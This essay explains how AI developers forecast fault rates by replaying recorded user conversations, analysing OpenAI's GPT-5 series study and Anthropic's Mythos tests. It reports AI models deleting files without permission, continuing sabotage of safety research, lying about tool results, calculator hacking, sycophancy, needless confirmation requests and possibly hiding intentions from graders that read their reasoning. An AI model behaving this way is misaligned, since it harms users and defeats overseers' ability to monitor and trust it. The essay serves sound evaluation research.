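forecast / actual = [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) / r_c(5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4 → 5.4)]

Errors from the replay software and from the use of older conversations multiply, so they can cancel. If the software halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is exactly right, and someone who looked only at the forecast would trust it too much. For GPT-5.4, the replay software caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been about 2.5×.

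This control corresponds to Applied Intuition's check on unchanged stretches of a drive, but it has to compare rates over thousands of replies because a model's replies vary from run to run.

OpenAI can run the control on GPT-5.4 only after release, because it needs GPT-5.4's own traffic. But a developer can run it on the source model at any time, since it already knows that model's real rates. If a fault appears much less often in GPT-5.2's replays than in its real use, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is probably too low as well. To forecast the direction of a change, Williams and colleagues compare the old model's simulated rate with the new model's simulated rate, so an error that affects both matters less. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 and the real rate from 17.8 to 39.0, so the forecast direction was right even though both simulated rates were too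 low.

The control matters even more when testers choose prefixes because something went wrong next. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test built from its employees' Claude Code sessions. Anthropic found sessions where Mythos Preview or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping running jobs. It cut each session just before that action, had both models choose the next action, and used another model to judge whether each choice was destructive.

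Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even though every prefix came from a session where a model had done so. These sessions were chosen because they went wrong, which was partly bad luck, so the same model will often behave well on a second try. Suppose a developer replayed only its new model on such sessions and found that it acted destructively in 30% of them. The developer might report a large improvement over the recorded 100%, even though the old model would also have acted destructively in only 30% on a second try.

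Anthropic therefore resampled both models on prefixes from each model's sessions. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which set was used. The finding that it was less destructive is more trustworthy than any single figure for the improvement.

### Reaching the end of a long session with one reply

Some faults appear only deep into a long session, when an agent has tried several fixes, a tool keeps failing and the user is losing patience. To bring a candidate to step 200 from the beginning, a tester has to run every step and supply a result for every tool call. With a recorded prefix cut at step 200, the candidate only reads the history and writes one reply. Reading that history takes more compute for late cuts than for early ones, but far less than running 200 new steps.

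Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows why tests built from records of real use are attractive. Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours to run about a dozen sets of tests before letting it work as an agent on internal systems. One of them replayed a week of real prompts that employees had given to coding agents. The tests found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and Anthropic went ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic concluded that it had not pushed the model hard enough in long agent sessions, partly because its automated tester has trouble faking very long histories and partly because the worst behaviour is rare.

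Real long records solve the first of these problems, and a large supply of them helps with the second. They don't guarantee success, since the replayed prompts were among the tests that missed the behaviour. As in the treasurer's conversation, the candidate might also never have reached that point on its own, and a single reply won't reveal this. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is reassuring for ordinary chats, but it may not hold for agents that run for hours.

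### Searching for faults that nobody has listed

Step 3 is meant to catch faults that no grader checks for yet. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new fault in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. Their automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. They established this only after they knew about the fault, and they describe it as limited evidence from one fairly common behaviour.

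The audit found no new faults in about 700,000 sampled real conversations with GPT-5.4, so there is some confidence that no new fault was more common than 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than 10 times in only about one in 200 samples. This limit assumes that the audit notices every new fault that appears at least 10 times, which nobody has tested on more than one fault.

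Another way to find unknown faults is to start from how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The models then looked for anything the assistant had done wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

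One of Sheahan's cases is close to the treasurer's. A user asked for an Excel macro that would delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should clear some cells or remove whole rows. The assistant wrote a macro that removed whole rows, without asking and without a backup. The user ran it, lost all their data, and complained. In another conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background and deliver later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

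Users' mood is an imperfect guide, because people also get annoyed when an assistant rightly refuses something, and they can be delighted with a reply that harms them. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user wanted help writing messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system selected the conversation because it misclassified the distress in those messages as the user's own, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

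The search by mood needs the user's next message, and a replay ends before anyone has run the macro or got upset. Sheahan points out that the Excel fault would be hard to detect without the user's complaint. The search by mood can therefore find faults only in models that people already use, though graders can then check the next candidate for those faults. The audit in step 3 has to recognize a new fault from the reply alone.

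Some faults also show up only across several replies. Sheahan describes an assistant that ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help instead of getting on with the task. Each offer was harmless by itself. A grader that labels just the last reply could catch this only if it were instructed to compare that reply with the earlier ones.

### Editing the record before resuming it

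A tester can also edit the prefix, as an engineer might add a pedestrian to a recorded drive. The candidate answers the original and edited versions many times each, and any difference in the fault rate beyond chance comes from the edit. Suppose the tester removes the treasurer's remark in turn 4 about the two Anna Bergs. If the candidate deletes the second Anna's row equally often with and without the remark, it was not using the remark. The tester could also insert a line in which the assistant claims to have saved a backup, and see whether the candidate checks that the backup exists before relying on it.

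Editing one part of a conversation can break another. If the assistant mentioned "both Annas" in turn 5, that reply refers to nothing once the remark is removed. A driving simulator will stop an added car from accelerating impossibly fast, but no equivalent tool checks whether an edited conversation still makes sense. The tester has to reread the whole history or have another model do it.

Published tests that edit real conversations in this way are hard to find, but several come close. Anthropic's post on well-being describes a test that changes the model and leaves the history alone. The company took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly. The new model treats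 those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test measures how well it recovers from another model's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so in 37%. Anthropic sees room for improvement in these results. But the figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct.

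Inserting turns into a conversation comes closer to editing a record. To test Mythos 5, Anthropic had an investigator model set up scenarios and probe the new model's behaviour. Of these scenarios, 86 began from real internal sessions that an automated screen had picked as good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. Separately, the investigator could insert harmful turns written as if Mythos 5 had produced them, and see whether the model continued the harmful behaviour. Mythos 5 was more likely to do so than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. Inserting such turns into the real sessions would produce edited records of real use.

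Outside testers of Mythos Preview measured the effect of a bad history more directly by having the model continue AI safety research sessions that already contained small acts of sabotage. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. In the testers' other scenarios, which had no such history, Mythos Preview never sabotaged anything. The testers caution that in real use, a model would encounter a history of sabotage only if it had begun the sabotage itself. These rates measure how the model reacts to a bad history, so a developer would still need to know how often such histories occur.

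The academic paper *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* edits in the opposite direction, rewriting artificial test prompts to resemble real use. After this rewriting, deceptive replies fell by about 25% and refusals rose by about 13%. A clumsy edit that makes a real conversation less natural could therefore also change the result, for reasons unrelated to the edit's purpose. Real sessions can also serve purely as a comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used them this way in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which compares real Claude Code sessions with sessions that its test software produced on ordinary tasks.

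### What carries over from driving

The basic idea carries over from driving with little change, but text has no agreed equivalent to measuring divergence as the distance in metres between the simulated car and the recorded one. "I deleted two rows" and "I deleted three rows" differ by one word, yet one of them may mean that a choir member has lost her place on the list. Two replies with no sentence in common, meanwhile, may do exactly the same thing. Driving engineers can set a time limit on a rerun, whereas OpenAI stops after one reply, whether that reply matches the record or departs from it completely.

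| | Recorded drives | Recorded conversations | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The car's position, speed and sensor data at the cut | All the text and settings the model received up to the cut | Yes, if the record is complete |
| Check on the replay itself | An unchanged rerun should stay near the recorded path | A model replayed on its own conversations should show its real fault rates | Yes, with rates in place of a path |
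| Edited records | The engineer adds a pedestrian or changes the weather | The tester removes a remark or inserts a reply | Partly, because nothing checks the edited text for consistency |
| Limits on what can happen next | Known physics limits how fast cars and people can move | No known law limits what a user writes or a tool returns | No |
| Time until the outcome is clear | Usually a few seconds | One reply for some faults, many turns or weeks for others | Only for faults visible in one reply |
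| Distance from the record | Metres between the simulated and the recorded car | No agreed measure | No |
| What counts as a fault | Contact, graded by speed and angle | A grader's judgement under written instructions | Partly, because the grader can be wrong |

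## How well replays predict behaviour after release

A developer can check a replay's forecast once people are using the new model. The most detailed published check is by Williams and colleagues, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply, between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

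The researchers could forecast only three of the four releases, because no earlier model in the series could supply prefixes for GPT-5. GPT-5.1 answered prefixes from GPT-5's conversations, GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.1's, and GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.2's (there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking). Each forecast covered 20 faults, which gave 60 forecast rates to compare with real ones. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates already existed. They finalized the forecasts before looking at the outcome only for GPT-5.4, so that release is the strictest test.

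### What the forecasts had to beat

Whether a forecast is useful depends on what the developer would have guessed without it. The simplest guess is that the new model will show each fault as often as the old one did. This previous-rate baseline takes almost no work, because the developer already knows the old model's rates.

The other baseline is Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already uses in release decisions. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and a model's score is the share of its replies that break OpenAI's policies. The test covers nine of the 20 faults, all of them kinds of harmful content. Scores are far higher than the rates in ordinary use, as expected with prompts chosen for their difficulty. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant prompts but in 0.039% of replies in ordinary use.

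To turn such a score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a straight line for each fault, log(real rate) = α × log(score) + β, to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models. They then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's real rate from its score. Three points are a weak basis for a line. On hateful content, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 11.7%, 15.9% and 2.1%, while their real rates were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2's score was less than a fifth of GPT-5's, but its real rate was higher. The line through these points is nearly flat, so GPT-5.4's score hardly affects the estimate. For extremism, all three earlier models scored 0%, so their scores provide no basis for fitting a line.

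### Multiplicative error, worked through for hateful content

The researchers measure each forecast's multiplicative error, which is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×, and a forecast of half or double the real rate has an error of 2×.

Replay gave the closest of three forecasts for the rate of hateful content in GPT-5.4, though all three were too low. The real rate was 39.0 per 100,000 replies. The replay forecast was 25.1, an error of 39.0 / 25.1 = 1.55×. The previous-rate baseline, which is GPT-5.2's rate after the small correction for rare faults, was 17.9, an error of 2.18×. The forecast from Challenging Prompts was 18.6, an error of 2.10×.

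A ratio measures prediction error better than a difference does because some faults are much more common than others. An error of 10 per 100,000 would be small for fabricated facts, which GPT-5.4 presented in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but it would be more than double the rate for extremism, which was 4.6 per 100,000.

### Getting the direction right

The most basic question before a release is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues concentrate on faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Among the nine faults that Challenging Prompts covers, there were 13 such changes over the three releases. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts for 7. The replay's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it forecast would fall but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Challenging Prompts also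 missed this increase. Over all 20 faults, the replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases involving only two faults. Three of the cases involved extremism, and in those three neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe replies to the challenging prompts. The researchers counted these ties as wrong, which is defensible because a test that can't detect a rare fault is a poor guide to it. The other two cases involved help with violent crime, and Challenging Prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction. Five cases from two faults are still little evidence for a general claim about the methods.

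The restriction to large changes also matters, because a developer can't know before release which faults will change a lot. Over all 27 changes, the replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. On the 14 small changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9, so neither did much better than chance. Small changes are less important and partly noise, but a reader who sees only the headline figure of 92% will expect too much. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives that figure without saying that it applies only to large changes.

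### Getting the rate right

Predicting a behaviour's rate is more useful than predicting only the direction of change, and the overall figures for rates also look good. Across the 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a line. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

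The correlation between forecast and actual rates overstates how well replay predicts behaviour, because some faults are hundreds of times as common as others and any method that ranks fabricated facts above extremism will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates of the 20 faults give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as forecasts. The median error is about 1.5× for both, so on a typical fault the replay forecast was no more accurate than the previous model's rate. If replay has an advantage, it must be on faults whose rates changed between models.

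The table gives seven of the 20 faults, chosen to include the replay's best and worst results. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the replay | Error of the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
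| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast of how often models misreport or invent tool results. GPT-5.4 did this about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. Across all 20 faults, the replay had the smaller error for 11. These included 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less.

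### The test that the replay did not pass

Before they looked at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of whether the replay beats the previous rate overall. It uses a different score, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a forecast makes the result that actually occurred:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies sampled, and K is the number of those replies that contained the fault. A lower score is better. This rule gives more weight to common faults than multiplicative error does. For example, if a forecast is half the real rate, the penalty is ten times as large for a fault that is ten times as common.

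For each of 20 faults, the researchers subtracted the score of the baseline, which was the previous rate, from the replay's score. They then averaged the differences and found that the replay did slightly worse than the baseline. To check how easily chance could produce this average, they used a test based on the idea that if the two methods were equally good, any of the differences could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test goes through every combination of signs, about a million for 20 faults, and counts how many favour the replay at least as much as the real result did. Here 66% did (p = 0.66), so the result does not support the claim that replay forecasts are more accurate overall.

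A few common faults determine this average. The replay's forecast for fabricated facts was so poor that leaving out that fault would have made the total favour the replay. Leaving out lying about tools would have made the total about two and a half times as unfavourable to the replay. So the test didn't establish that the previous rate is better, either. With 20 faults and a score dominated by a few of them, it could have detected only a large and consistent advantage.

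The researchers give two reasons for the result. GPT-5.4 committed many faults about as often as GPT-5.2, so the previous rate was hard to beat as a prediction. Their replay software also had a steady bias, which hurt predictions most where the real rate barely changed. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, so the replay correctly found little change, but both figures were well below the real ones.

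That suggests an obvious correction, which is to multiply the old model's real rate by the proportional change seen in simulation. For harassment this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4, an error of 1.2× instead of 1.7×. Across the nine harmful-content faults for which both simulated rates are published, the correction reduces the median error from about 1.5× to 1.25×, compared with 1.4× for the previous rate. This is weak evidence, because it covers only nine faults and was checked after the outcome was known, but OpenAI could test the correction properly on its next release at no extra cost.

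The replay scored better than the Challenging Prompts baseline on 6 of 9 faults (p = 0.047), including all 4 that changed by at least 1.5×. Nearly all of its margin comes from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. On the last two, GPT-5.4 had given no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts, so the baseline's fitted lines gave estimates of 0.7 and 0.1 per 100,000, when the real rates were 11.4 and 4.6. Williams and colleagues say the result should not be called confirmatory despite the p-value, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

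### Three versions of the GPT-5.4 comparison

Registering a forecast means filing it in a public archive before the outcome is known, so that nobody can change it afterwards. OpenAI's team did this on the Open Science Framework, a free archive that many scientists use. The history is more complicated than the word "pre-registered" in OpenAI's summary of the study suggests.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which the paper describes as before the release. But the release appears to have been on 5 March, because OpenAI published the GPT-5.4 system card that day and the measurement of real rates, planned to start seven days after release, began on 12 March. Time zones may explain the one-day discrepancy, which makes no practical difference because conversations from the first week aren't counted.

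After the release, the team made the replay software more realistic and produced new forecasts, which it filed on 20 April. The categories, measuring period, hypotheses and scoring stayed the same. According to the team, none of its members looked at the real rates until 21 April, so the new forecasts were still blind to the outcome.

Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's real rate for fabricated facts, which the April registration gave as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong figure made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

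| Forecasts | Faults where the replay beats the previous rate | p | Faults where it beats Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first registration | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, improved software | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections to the baselines | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The original forecasts did not clearly beat either baseline. The improved software helped in both comparisons, but the most striking figure in the table, 0.006, depended on the faulty Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting the copying error alone accounts for the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66.

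Both corrections were unfavourable to OpenAI's own method, and the team reported them alongside the earlier results, so readers can see what changed and when. That counts in the study's favour. But the copying error shows how much could depend on one number in a comparison that nobody outside the company could check against the original data.

### Why the largest errors came from the replay itself

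The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the fault that appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain the difference, because a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and about three at the forecast rate. The previous rate, 11.0, would have been a much better forecast. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

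The control described earlier, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, shows where such errors arise. The researchers use "environment fidelity error" for errors caused by the replay's software, settings or tools, and "prefix fidelity error" for those caused by the older conversations.

For most of the faults with large errors, including calculator hacking, the error came from differences between the replay environment and ChatGPT's. The researchers had expected the change of prefixes to matter more, because people may use a new model differently from an old one. Calculator hacking would be sensitive to the environment because it can occur only when the model has a browser and is inclined to use it, so a small difference in how the replay presents the browser could remove most cases. Hateful replies need no tool, and the error for them was modest.

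OpenAI treats this as good news, because engineers can improve the software more easily than they can predict what users will do next. But GPT-5.4 had similar abilities to GPT-5.2, and people probably used the two in similar ways. The researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a large jump in a model's abilities or tools, which might lead to very different conversations. The prefixes could then become the bigger problem, which improving the software would not fix.

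The age of the prefixes may also matter. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March, about six weeks later. They chose a long period to cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal effects. They later compared fault rates week by week and found that the typical fault's rate varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from that model to the next. For the quarter of faults that varied most, the change between models was larger.

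The cause isn't clear, since OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other changes during those weeks. The researchers now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts. The variation also makes the previous-rate baseline less definite, because GPT-5.2's rate depends on which weeks one counts.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

The same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labels both the replayed and the real replies, so a close match between forecast and outcome shows only that it flagged about the same share of each. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, and say the graders may be imperfect.

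Graders for faults that involve deception have to read the model's hidden reasoning as well as its reply. A fabricated fact, for example, is defined as something the model presents as true after its reasoning has indicated that it isn't. If a later model had the same doubts but left them out of its reasoning, the grader would miss the fault, and the measured rate would fall although users were no better off. The forecast would fall too, so it would still look accurate when checked after release. Williams and colleagues mention three ways a model's reasoning could stop revealing such doubts: future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps, or learn to hide their intentions.

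There is one piece of evidence on how much the reasoning contributes. In forecasts from the public WildChat conversations, the average error for the deception faults was 2.5× when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1× when it could not, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.115). This is mildly reassuring for outsiders, who can't see the reasoning, but it isn't evidence about models that have learned to hide something.

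The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test of a similar grader, which looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI employees' coding sessions. OpenAI ran the grader ten times on each of 21 real sessions that staff had judged to contain serious misbehaviour, and it rated them serious 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed each session's category of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions, to imitate a fault that nobody had thought of. The grader still detected a problem in 95% of the serious cases, but rated fewer than half of them serious. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read sessions rated serious, so most such cases would have gone unread. Graders of this kind seem good at finding faults they have been told about but much worse at judging how serious new ones are.

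### A developer marking its own work

OpenAI built the models, chose the 20 faults, wrote the graders' instructions, made the forecasts and measured the outcomes. It also has an interest in showing that it can predict how its products will behave. None of this implies bad faith. The team publicly registered its forecasts, published the rate for every fault and reported a failed test as a failure, all of which a company bent on a good result would have avoided. The calculations above that compare the replay with the previous rate are possible only because those figures are public.

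Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study, however, because the conversations are private. No independent test of the GPT-5.4 forecasts appears to have been published. An outside auditor could replay public conversations, but the results would be weaker, and the auditor would still need the real rates from OpenAI for comparison. A practical improvement would be to let an outside party run the frozen graders on the new model's traffic and publish the score. OpenAI would keep the conversations but would no longer be the only party to see the results before publication.

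### Forecasts published with later models

OpenAI has included replay forecasts in its system cards since GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the forecasts a pilot, used mainly to look for signs that the new model was getting worse. It concluded that very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely. After the release, 5 of the 20 faults were more than twice as common as in GPT-5.2, including extremism and lying about tools. Whether the conclusion held up depends on what counts as very significant. All five faults remained rare, but a forecast should catch changes like the threefold increase in lying about tools.

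The same card allows a small check on the later revision. Before release, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The April forecast, made with the improved software, was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4. If OpenAI graded all three in the same way, the improved software made the harassment forecast less accurate, even though it improved the results overall.

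For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 and forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000. It said the method was still experimental and had sometimes significant biases, which it found by comparing GPT-5.4's real rates with its rates in replays. OpenAI also forecast more fabricated facts than for GPT-5.4, but suspected that part of the increase wasn't real, because removing personal details from the conversations may have caused the grader to flag fabrications that weren't there.

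Nobody will learn how accurate those forecasts were, because OpenAI changed its replay software too much after making them. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company says that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the earlier estimates, and that it will make such checks a priority in future cards. Improving the software was the right response to the errors in the GPT-5.4 study. But Williams and colleagues had called the check after release an integral part of the method, and OpenAI couldn't do it for the first release after the study. It could have avoided this by keeping the old software and graders running until it had measured the real rates.

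The GPT-5.6 card covers three models, but OpenAI ran the replay only for Sol, the flagship. The replay predicted about the same amount of harmful content overall as for GPT-5.5, with sexual content up by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health down by about 40%. Only these two changes were statistically significant, and OpenAI's threshold was lenient. On average, the test would flag one in ten faults that had not changed, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many at once. OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not alter the model's overall risk.

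The card reports better results for the replay environment. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2×, and the larger errors were mostly in rare faults, where chance alone could produce them. This test measures only the error from the software and leaves out the effect of older prefixes, so the difference from the 1.5× in the GPT-5 study doesn't show that forecasts improved by that much.

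Figures from different system cards can't be compared either. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the figure in the previous card, yet it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of harmful content overall. Most of the drop probably comes from changes in how the company replays and grades conversations.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the model's system card reports a deployment simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra's replay produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI still relies on the older kind of test too, and its safety overview for Astra cites safer replies to challenging requests taken from real use. As of early October, the company does not seem to have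 published a comparison of its forecasts for GPT-5.6 or Astra with how those models behaved after release.

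## Which records are replayed and what they leave out

OpenAI's published forecasts describe the conversations the company chose to sample. If a fault occurs only in conversations outside that sample, better replay software and graders won't find it.

### What OpenAI left out of its ChatGPT sample

Williams and colleagues left out seven kinds of record from their study of the GPT-5 series. The right-hand column of the table is conjecture based on how people tend to use each product.

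| Left out | What the sample may miss |
|---|---|
| Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history | Subjects that people want no trace of, such as an illness or trouble with the law |
| Users who don't let OpenAI improve its models with their data | Cautious people, and professionals who have to protect clients' secrets |
| Conversations with attached files | Misread contracts, and spreadsheet errors like the treasurer's |
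| ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies | Work with internal documents, where a made-up figure can end up in a report |
| API traffic, which comes from other companies' programs | Unfamiliar system prompts, and automated requests whose answers nobody reads |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Deleted files and other damage that a model does through tools |
| OpenAI's own employees | Unusually demanding use by people who know the models well |

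Some of these choices are easy to defend. OpenAI's privacy policy rules out using conversations from people who refused permission, and removing employees' conversations probably makes the sample more typical. But the filters remove much of the use in which a model can do serious damage.

The check after release can't reveal this problem because OpenAI filtered the new model's conversations in the same way. Suppose the excluded conversations contain 30% of all replies, and a fault occurs in 60 of every 100,000 replies there but 20 of every 100,000 elsewhere. The overall rate is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 per 100,000. A forecast of 20 would match OpenAI's check exactly, even though the overall rate was 1.6 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

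OpenAI ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 of its employees' Codex sessions, which covered some of what was missing. It sampled only sessions for which it had the complete code as it stood at the time. That makes the replay more faithful, but it may exclude sessions that mostly changed things outside the code, such as a cloud server.

### Long windows and recent ones

The developer must also decide which dates to sample from. OpenAI took its prefixes for GPT-5.1 from 14 weeks of conversations with GPT-5, those for GPT-5.2 from four weeks with GPT-5.1, and those for GPT-5.4 from about seven weeks with GPT-5.2.

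Records from the seven weeks starting in mid-December cover both the holidays, when people plan meals and presents, and late January, when students are writing essays again. Records from a single recent week might be full of questions about one news story.

The week-by-week comparison mentioned earlier supports replaying records from a recent period, because a typical fault's rate varied more during one model's time in use than it changed between models. The researchers left out weeks with fewer than half the usual number of samples, so weeks with very few samples can't explain the result. They also left out GPT-5.4 because they had only two weeks of its conversations.

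Suppose a fault's weekly rates are 10, 10, 10 and 20 per 100,000. Averaging all four weeks gives a forecast of 12.5, while using only the latest week gives 20. The higher forecast is better if users have permanently taken up a riskier kind of task, but 12.5 will probably be closer if a passing event caused the jump. The developer often can't tell which it is before the release, so a sensible precaution is to make both forecasts and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

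### How rare a fault can be and still turn up

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss faults that are rare enough. OpenAI puts the limit of detection in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain a fault that rare once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it wouldn't contain it.

The search for new faults in GPT-5.4's real conversations needed a stricter rule, because a grader can easily overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new faults and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each.

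The remaining question is how common a fault must be to have no more than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If λ is the average number of appearances in a sample of a given size, the chance of fewer than ten is very nearly

P(fewer than 10) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

With 700,000 conversations, this gives:

| Real rate per 100,000 | Average appearances (λ) | Chance of fewer than ten |
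|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 10 | 46% |
| 2.14 | 15 | 7% |
| 2.86 | 20 | 0.5% |

The chance that a fault appears fewer than ten times falls to 0.5% when λ, its average number of appearances, reaches 20. That is a rate of 20 / 700,000, or about 0.003%. A fault half as common would appear ten times on average, and has almost an even chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed number of appearances the audit needs to detect a fault. If it needed 30, λ would have to be about 46, and the detectable rate would rise to 6.6 per 100,000.

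Catastrophic faults may be far rarer than this. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about 200 million to meet the rule of ten. Yet a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

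False alarms make the search even harder. If a grader wrongly flags one reply in 100,000, a sample of a million contains about ten false alarms and most likely no real case. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correct the estimate for the resulting bias. That could greatly reduce the number of replays, provided the developer can tell in advance which conversations are dangerous.

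### Why new abilities escape old prefixes

A larger sample helps only if the old conversations contain the situation that produces the fault. The overall fault rate is the sum, over all situations, of how common each situation is multiplied by how often the model fails in it. A replay can estimate how often the model fails in situations that are in the record. A situation missing from the record adds nothing to the forecast, however many prefixes the developer samples.

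Suppose the treasurer's assistant gains the ability to send emails. After the release, 2% of conversations use it, and in one in 500 of those the assistant writes to the wrong person. That is 4 faults per 100,000 conversations. An audit of 700,000 real conversations would find about 28 cases on average and would very probably pass the threshold of ten. A replay of old conversations in which nobody could send email would show none, even if it covered 700 million.

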